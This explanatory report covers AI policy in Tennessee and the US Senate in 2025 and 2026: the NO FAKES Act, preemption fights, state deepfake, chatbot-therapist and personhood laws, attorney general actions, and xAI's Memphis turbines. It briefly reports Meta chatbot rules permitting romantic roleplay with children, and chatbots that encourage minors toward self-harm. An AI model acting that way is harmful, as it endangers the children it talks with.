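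Blackburn tried to combine these concerns in one bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She published a summary in December 2025 and a discussion draft on March 18, 2026, two days before the White House released its framework. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that she told a hearing that week the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this". Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that the draft includes the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act, safety rules for chatbots and a duty of care for AI developers. The draft would also phase out Section 230.

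Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the draft as overriding at least some state AI laws while preserving some state consumer-protection powers. In her more specific December summary, Blackburn proposed preempting state rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks, as well as most state laws on digital replicas. Generally applicable laws, including common law, would remain in force.

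The second category is consistent with Blackburn's defense of Tennessee's voice-imitation law the previous summer, because she never opposed preemption as such. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, excerpted in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, she said, "Until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium". She objected to removing state protections before federal ones existed, and a bill that introduces federal protections as it removes state ones meets that objection.

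The change in Blackburn's rhetoric is harder to explain away. In July 2025 she credited the states with acting while the Senate failed to. By March she was blaming "the patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation", language very close to Cruz's argument for the moratorium. Her plan on catastrophic risk also goes beyond protecting "kids, creators, and conservatives". If the federal duty of care proved weaker than the state rules it replaced, states would lose protections in the kind of trade she refused in 2025.

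### How the NO FAKES bill would work

The NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn wrote with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, came closer to passing than any other part of her program. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the May 2026 version, S. 4591, as the fourth in about three years. The other lead Senate sponsors were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

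*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists three changes in the new version: a counter-notice procedure, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for music streaming. The 2025 text is therefore still a useful guide to the rest of the bill's design, although the Judiciary Committee replaced the wording again in June.

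The bill would give every individual, famous or not, a federal property right to control digital replicas of their own voice and visual likeness. People could license the right but not sell it during their lifetime. The 2025 text limited most licenses to ten years, which is meant to stop a young singer from permanently signing away their voice. After death, the right would last ten years, and heirs who kept using it could renew it for up to 70 years in total, while Tennessee's right has no maximum term.

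Anyone who published a replica knowing that the person it depicts had not agreed would be liable. In the earlier example of the invented Nashville singer Mara Dell, Tom would be liable under both federal and Tennessee law for posting "Night Bus". A human singer who imitated Dell would not be liable under federal law, because a digital replica has to be computer-generated. The suit over the Cash imitator in Coca-Cola's commercial would therefore still depend on state law.

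The 2025 text also covered products "primarily designed" to make unauthorized replicas of a specifically identified individual or individuals. Because the text includes the plural, an app offering 500 singers' voices would have a much weaker defense than under Tennessee's tool provision. A general music generator such as Suno could still argue strongly that the 2025 text doesn't cover it.

The next part of the bill concerns platforms, and it works in stages:

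1. Dell, or someone acting for her, notifies the streaming site that "Night Bus" is an unauthorized replica.
2. The site removes the song as soon as is technically and practically feasible. Under the 2025 text, many sites also had to use a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file, to find other copies and block new uploads.
3. Tom can send a counter-notice if he thinks the removal was a mistake, for example because the song is a parody. This is the step that the sponsors added in 2026.
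4. If the site follows the procedure, it is protected from damages. If it knowingly leaves the replica up, Dell can sue it.

The site could not rely on Section 230, because the sponsors classify the new right as intellectual property. For digital replicas, this classification would resolve the split among federal appeals courts.

Damages can reach $750,000 per work. In the 2025 text, that ceiling applied to online services that had not made a good-faith effort to comply. An individual uploader faced $5,000 per work or the actual damages, whichever was higher. Fixed damages give singers an advantage over Tennessee's law, because a free song may have produced no losses or profits to prove.

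The exclusions resemble Tennessee's and cover news, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. But the 2025 federal text did not tie them to the First Amendment, so a parodist could win without a constitutional argument. It did require commentary or parody to be "bona fide", and litigants would dispute that phrase's meaning.

### What would happen to the ELVIS Act

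The NO FAKES bill would mainly preempt future state laws on digital replicas. S&P Global (2026) describes it as preserving existing state laws. The 2025 version set the cutoff at January 2, 2025, six months after the ELVIS Act took effect. With that cutoff, all three of the Act's grounds of liability would survive, and a Tennessee singer could sue under both the Act and the federal law.

The head of the Nashville Songwriters Association International said the bill "emulates the ELVIS ACT", according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. States that had not passed a law like Tennessee's by the cutoff would lose most of their chance to do so. The bill would give their residents a federal right, but their legislatures could not add stricter protections against digital replicas, such as a right that lasts longer after death.

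Tennessee itself might have trouble amending the Act. If a court read "primary purpose" narrowly and the legislature responded with a broader definition, a company could argue that federal law preempts the new definition because, unlike the original provision, it came after the cutoff. The legislature would be safer fixing the tool provision before Congress acted.

These limits on the states are part of the bill's appeal to technology companies. OpenAI, YouTube, IBM and TikTok have endorsed it, alongside the major record labels and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The technology companies would accept a new liability in return for a single takedown procedure and fewer new state laws. Spotify and the Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, were more guarded, praising the 2026 version but saying there was still work to do.

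### The free-speech objection

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026 (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). By then, its Republican supporters included Bill Hagerty, Tennessee's other senator. The committee's text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), went to the full chamber on June 24.

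The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged the committee to reject the bill. Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The takedown system is the main reason to take this argument seriously. A platform risks a large judgment if it wrongly leaves a replica up but loses very little if it wrongly removes a joke, so most platforms will remove material when in doubt. Fingerprinting makes the problem worse because software can recognize a clip but can't reliably detect when a news program is showing it to expose it as fake.

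Coons says the sponsors strengthened the protections without compromising free speech. Their best evidence is the counter-notice, which gives wrongly accused users a remedy that the 2025 version lacked. But it works only after the removal, and only for people willing to dispute a legal claim. A delay of a week or two may be tolerable for a song, but a satirical video about a candidate could be worthless if the election passes before the video is restored.

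### Cruz blocks the bill

After the committee vote, the bill was again linked to preemption. Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package combining preemption, children's online safety and NO FAKES. Cruz told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

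Blackburn then tried to pass NO FAKES as a standalone bill. On September 30, she asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. She said the bill would protect "our creators in Tennessee and across the entire country" and denied that it threatened free speech. She presented it partly as a defense against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline.

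Cruz answered that the bill was not ready. He asked whether it could cover satire from sites like The Onion, or AI-generated images and videos like those Trump shares on social media. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object." Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings, technical review and committee votes, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

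Cruz's examples are obvious satire of public figures, which the bill's exclusions cover most clearly, and The Onion could afford to defend itself. His concern applies more strongly to small creators, whose work a platform might remove without looking closely. He had also supported the bill in committee three months earlier, when it already included the takedown system.

That has led to suspicion that Cruz was holding NO FAKES back to use in bargaining. The bill could help persuade senators like Blackburn to accept preemption, and passing it alone would remove that incentive. There is no direct evidence for this, and Cruz has a record of legislating on deepfakes. He pointed out on the floor that his own law against publishing sexually explicit images without consent, whether real or AI-generated, was the only major AI-related bill that this Congress had enacted. He had also blocked a different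 AI safety bill the day before.

Cruz objected again on November 17, but neither objection defeated the bill. Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary debate, but that takes floor time and, if opponents filibuster, 60 votes. The committee result and the range of sponsors suggest the bill could get 60 votes, though nobody has tested this.

### Governor-elect Blackburn

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on November 3, 2026, and will succeed Bill Lee in January. She was working on a draft of a national AI law during her campaign, and she drew two objections from Cruz, one before election day and one after.

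The NO FAKES Act will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Coons and Klobuchar could reintroduce it, but its lead Republican sponsors in the Senate, Blackburn and Tillis, are both leaving.

As governor, Blackburn will be able to sign or veto changes to the ELVIS Act, but she will have no vote on federal preemption. She will be bound by whatever Congress decides about state AI laws, including any version of the preemption she proposed as a senator.

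## Tennessee's other AI laws, its attorney general and its supercomputers

The ELVIS Act is only part of what Blackburn will inherit as governor. Between 2024 and 2026, Tennessee's legislature also passed laws on AI-generated sexual images, political deepfakes, AI products sold as therapists and the legal status of machines. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Baker Donelson, calls this approach "surgical, not sweeping", which is fair because each law deals with one problem and none sets general rules for how companies build or test AI models.

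| Law | What it covers | Penalty or remedy | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 2163 (2024) | AI-made images in child sexual exploitation crimes | Existing criminal penalties | July 1, 2024 |
| SB 741 (2025) | Tools designed to make sexual material showing minors | Class E felony to possess, Class C to distribute, Class B to produce | July 1, 2025 |
| SB 1346 (2025), the Preventing Deepfake Images Act | Disclosing realistic fake intimate images without consent | Civil damages; Class E or Class C felony | July 1, 2025 |
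| SB 837 (2026) | Excludes AI and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | None | April 23, 2026 |
| SB 1580 (2026) | Advertising an AI system as a mental health professional | $5,000 per violation; private lawsuits | July 1, 2026 |
| HB 1513 (2026) | Undisclosed deepfakes of candidates in political advertising | As introduced, a Class C misdemeanor and a candidate's right to sue | July 1, 2026 |

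### Sexual images of children and adults

Tennessee's child exploitation statute already covered computer-generated images. The enacted text in AGORA's *Tennessee HB 2163 (Sexual Exploitation of Children)* (2024) adds any image "created, adapted, or modified by artificial intelligence", so prosecutors no longer have to argue that the statute covers AI output. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography made without any real child, although governments can still punish obscene material. Tennessee prosecutions are therefore most likely to survive a constitutional challenge when an image shows an identifiable child or is legally obscene.

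A year later the legislature addressed the software itself with SB 741, which applies to tools designed to create sexual material showing minors that is "patently offensive," a phrase taken from obscenity law. Possessing such a tool is punishable by one to six years in prison, and producing one by eight to 30 years.

This law resembles the ELVIS Act's tool provision, but it also tells courts what to consider when deciding what a tool is for. LegiList's *SB 741* (2025), a bill summary, lists factors including the defendant's statements about the tool, its instructions and advertising, any illegal material the defendant possessed, expert testimony and the tool's legitimate uses. The last factor would favor a general image generator. A similar list in the ELVIS Act would help a court judge an app that offers 500 singers' voices, because the court could consider how the company sold it.

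The Preventing Deepfake Images Act protects adults as well as children. The bill as filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB1346* (2025), covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person that were digitally created or altered. The victim can sue anyone who discloses such an image while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the victim did not consent. Consent must be given in a signed, plain-language agreement, and agreeing to an image's creation does not count as agreeing to its release. Labeling the image as fake is not a defense.

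If a former boyfriend posted a fake nude image of Mara Dell, the invented singer, she could claim whatever he earned from it, plus either her actual damages or a fixed $150,000. She could also seek punitive damages and legal costs. As with the fixed damages in the NO FAKES bill, she could claim the $150,000 without proving a loss.

He could also face prosecution if he meant to harass or harm her, or if he knew the disclosure would hurt her or recklessly ignored that risk. Threatening to release the image is enough. The crime is normally a Class E felony, but it becomes a Class C felony, punishable by three to 15 years in prison, if the image could reasonably be expected to affect an election or other government proceeding, or to facilitate violence.

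The Act has two significant gaps. It punishes disclosing, threatening to disclose and soliciting disclosure, so someone who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private does not violate it. Before passing the bill, the Senate also added protection for online services, which, according to LegiList's *SB 1346* (2025), are not liable for content that someone else provides in violation of the Act. Victims who want a platform to remove an image have to rely mainly on federal law, including Cruz's Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request.

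In April 2026 the legislature created a civil claim for the intentional release of intimate images more generally (BillTrack50, *TN SB2041*, 2026), so people whose real images are released no longer depend on a law written for fakes.

### Deepfakes in political advertising

HB 1513, the Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act, requires a warning when a political message uses AI-generated audio or video to show a candidate saying or doing something that did not happen. Both chambers passed it unanimously.

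Its first test came within weeks, in a special election for Tennessee's 6th Congressional District. According to NewsChannel 5's *AI political ads draw scrutiny in the Tennessee 6th Congressional District race*, Johnny Garrett's campaign used AI to show Van Hilleary's campaign van driving into a swamp, and Hilleary's campaign used AI imagery of Garrett supporting LGBTQ causes. Neither ad carried a disclosure, though Garrett had voted for the law as a state representative.

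Both campaigns argued that the law does not apply to a federal race, a question its text does not address. Their argument is reasonable but not certain to win. Federal campaign finance law has a clause that overrides state law on federal elections, but courts have often read it narrowly. Hilleary's ad appears to depict a candidate doing something he did not do, which is what the law targets, while the other ad, with its van in a swamp, looks more like a cartoon.

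R Street Institute's *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513* raised a First Amendment objection before the bill passed. The Supreme Court has upheld rules requiring advertisers to disclose who paid for an ad, but this law requires a statement about the ad's content, which courts usually examine more strictly. The objection is strongest for obvious satire, where a warning spoils the joke and protects almost nobody, and weaker for a convincing fake confession released two days before an election.

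### Machines as people and as therapists

The personhood law, SB 837, has attracted more attention than its effect warrants. Its sponsors, Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, pointed to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The bill passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

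FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted law says that "person" in the Tennessee code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The law firm Orrick describes a broader law that also excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person". On either description, the law changes little in practice, because Tennessee had never treated software as a legal person. It mainly stops a future court from doing so. It does not shield companies, which are still legal persons and can be sued.

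SB 1580 is short but has more practical force. It forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system is, or can act as, a "qualified mental health professional". Governor Lee signed it on April 1, 2026. It lets private parties sue, so enforcement does not depend on the state (LexBlog, 2026).

The law regulates what companies claim about their chatbots, but not what the chatbots discuss. A chatbot may still talk about depression with a teenager, provided that nobody markets it as a therapist. It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot that tells one user, in a private chat, that it is a licensed psychologist. The company might argue that it represented nothing "to the public", a phrase that also causes problems in the ELVIS Act.

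### Chatbot bills that failed or became studies

SB 1580 was the only chatbot bill of 2026 to pass and set a rule. The *Research Plan* (2026) of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, covers three others.

The most drastic bill, SB 1493, would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI in ways that might cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. The original version made this a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder. It also covered training an AI to give emotional support in open-ended conversations, which could have included almost every general chatbot. Under the bill text (Tennessee General Assembly, 2026), a court could also have ordered a defendant to stop operating the AI and retrain it.

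On April 23, 2026, both chambers replaced all this with a study by TACIR. The governor signed the measure on May 22, and the report is due by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy. Blackburn will therefore receive it in her first weeks as governor.

The Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, SB 1700, would have kept companies from offering minors chatbots that could encourage or manipulate them into self-harm, violence or crime. LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026) describes an amendment that turned this bill, too, into a study of possible AI regulation, including existing federal law and pending federal action. TACIR will begin that study after finishing the first.

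The third bill, HB 1898, passed the House in April but not the Senate. It would have required AI developers to write safety plans, assess risks to children and report safety incidents to the attorney general. According to BillTrack50, it covered developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, as well as chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and are likely to attract minors. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) lists 16 sponsors, 15 of them Republicans. Blackburn's fellow Republicans in the Tennessee House therefore voted for a bill that her federal plan might have partly overridden.

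### Which of these laws preemption would have reached

A broad moratorium would have affected some of these laws much more than others. The criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes were the safest, because the 2025 House text exempted provisions with criminal penalties and the Blackburn-Cruz compromise listed child sexual abuse material among its protected subjects. The civil claim over fake intimate images also had a good chance of surviving because it covers images altered by any digital means, including ordinary photo editing. The personhood law requires nothing of AI companies, so there was little to suspend.

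SB 1580 would have been in much more danger because it is a civil law that applies only to AI. Tennessee could have argued that it merely extends to software the rule against people posing as licensed professionals, but a company would have replied that the legislature wrote a separate statute for AI. The political advertising law has the same weakness, though a criminal penalty might have saved part of it. Both laws took effect in 2026, so even a five-year pause that began in 2025 would have applied to them from their first day.

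The other exposed law is the Tennessee Information Protection Act, a consumer privacy law in force since July 2025 that never mentions AI. The House moratorium covered automated decisions as well as AI, and the privacy law lets people opt out of fully automated profiling that feeds into decisions about loans, housing, jobs, insurance or health care. It applies to companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue that handle personal information on at least 175,000 Tennessee consumers, or on 25,000 if they earn half their revenue from selling it. Companies must also assess the risks of certain profiling, and violations can cost up to $7,500 each.

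Among these laws, the moratorium threatened consumer protections far more than it did the criminal law. It would also have limited what the legislature could do after the TACIR studies.

### The AI Advisory Council

Tennessee also created an AI Advisory Council. The Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2325*, enacted in 2024, directed the council to advise the governor on how Tennesseans could gain the full economic benefit of AI and how state and local government could use it responsibly to become more efficient. The council's assigned topics did not include protecting consumers from AI companies.

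The council first met in August 2024. Its co-chairs in 2025 were Jim Bryson, the state's finance commissioner, and Kristin Darby, the state's chief information officer (miltcapps, 2025, *Tennessee AI Advisory Council reconvenes Aug. 11 as AI challenges rise*). The council's *Status Report to the General Assembly* (2025) describes the members as drawn from "diverse sectors."

The council released its first action plan on November 24, 2025. The State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025) presents the plan as a roadmap for government, education and industry that aims to improve public services, strengthen the economy and train the workforce. The council's recommendations are not binding.

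A separate 2024 law required public universities and local school boards to adopt policies on AI use by students and staff, according to MultiState's *Tennessee AI Policy Overview*. But the 2026 charter of the Tennessee AI Advisory Council still lists moving from "ad hoc" guidance to a coherent education strategy as a goal. The council must submit another report by December 31, 2026, and a final one before the law that created the council expires at the end of 2028.

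### Attorney General Skrmetti

Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, has acted on chatbots more through letters than lawsuits. In May 2025 he joined 28 attorneys general in questioning Meta over reports that its AI assistant could expose children to sexual content. That August he helped lead a letter from 44 attorneys general to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI.

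The August letter followed the disclosure of internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". In the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), Skrmetti distinguished between an algorithm that goes wrong and managers who approve such rules. The distinction matters legally because written approval is much better evidence of what a company knew than a malfunction is. Meta had already said it had removed the passages. The letter imposed no duties or penalties, and its force came from the states' threat to sue under their existing laws.

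Some states have since done so. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tennessee's attorney general was not among them.

Skrmetti's largest result against a technology company is a $17.1 billion multistate settlement with Meta, which he announced in August 2026. It also requires new safety features for children on Instagram and Facebook. He had sued Meta in a Tennessee court in 2023 under the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. At trial, his office told jurors that Meta's own research had revealed harm to teenagers' mental health but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*.

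Skrmetti has also used antitrust law against pricing software. Tennessee joined the federal government and other states in suing RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. In June 2026 he announced a $7 million settlement with LivCor, a property manager, over allegations that it used the software and competitors' confidential data to raise rents. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Newsroom* (2026) lists both settlements.

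Neither case needed an AI statute, so supporters of preemption can fairly cite them as evidence that general laws already cover much harmful technology. But Skrmetti has opposed federal bills that he thinks would weaken the states' role. He and 39 other attorneys general signed the May 2025 letter against the moratorium. In February 2026 he and others urged Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act but objected to the broad preemption in the House version. In May he opposed another House bill, the KIDS Act, on similar grounds.

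### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The dispute over Colossus, the supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, is about whether regulators properly authorized the pollution from its power supply. Preempting state AI laws would barely affect it, because the Clean Air Act treats a gas turbine at a data center much like one at a factory.

xAI opened Colossus in a former appliance factory in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips and soon doubled the number. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that serves the region, approved 150 megawatts in November 2024, and xAI sought 300 in all. To avoid waiting, the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

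In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines with a combined capacity of roughly 420 megawatts. xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. The nearest neighborhoods include Boxtown, a historically Black community that already has heavy industry nearby.

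County health officials had accepted that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed less than a year. The law center argued that the Clean Air Act has no such exemption for turbines of this size. In June 2025 the NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the Act requires before a private lawsuit. On July 2 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, valid until January 2, 2027. Local groups appealed.

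xAI maintained that it was following the law and said that the permitted turbines would have modern pollution controls. Mayor Paul Young defended the project mainly for its tax revenue, and the city decided to spend a quarter of xAI's city property taxes on nearby neighborhoods. City-commissioned air tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured. They did not measure ozone, the main component of smog, so they could not settle the complaint.

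The federal Environmental Protection Agency undercut the "temporary" argument in January 2026 with a new rule clarifying that such portable turbines still need permits. By then much of the dispute had moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second Memphis data center. Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in federal court in April over turbines that it said xAI was already running without a permit. Some of the turbines' pollution may reach Memphis residents, but Tennessee does not control the permits.

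### Oak Ridge

At the other end of the state, the Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers from across the country compete for time on its supercomputers. In 2022, the laboratory's Frontier became the first officially ranked system to pass a billion billion calculations per second. Scientists use it for simulations and for training AI models. In October 2025, the department announced two more systems with the chipmaker AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise: Lux, an AI cluster planned for 2026, and Discovery, Frontier's successor, due for delivery in 2028.
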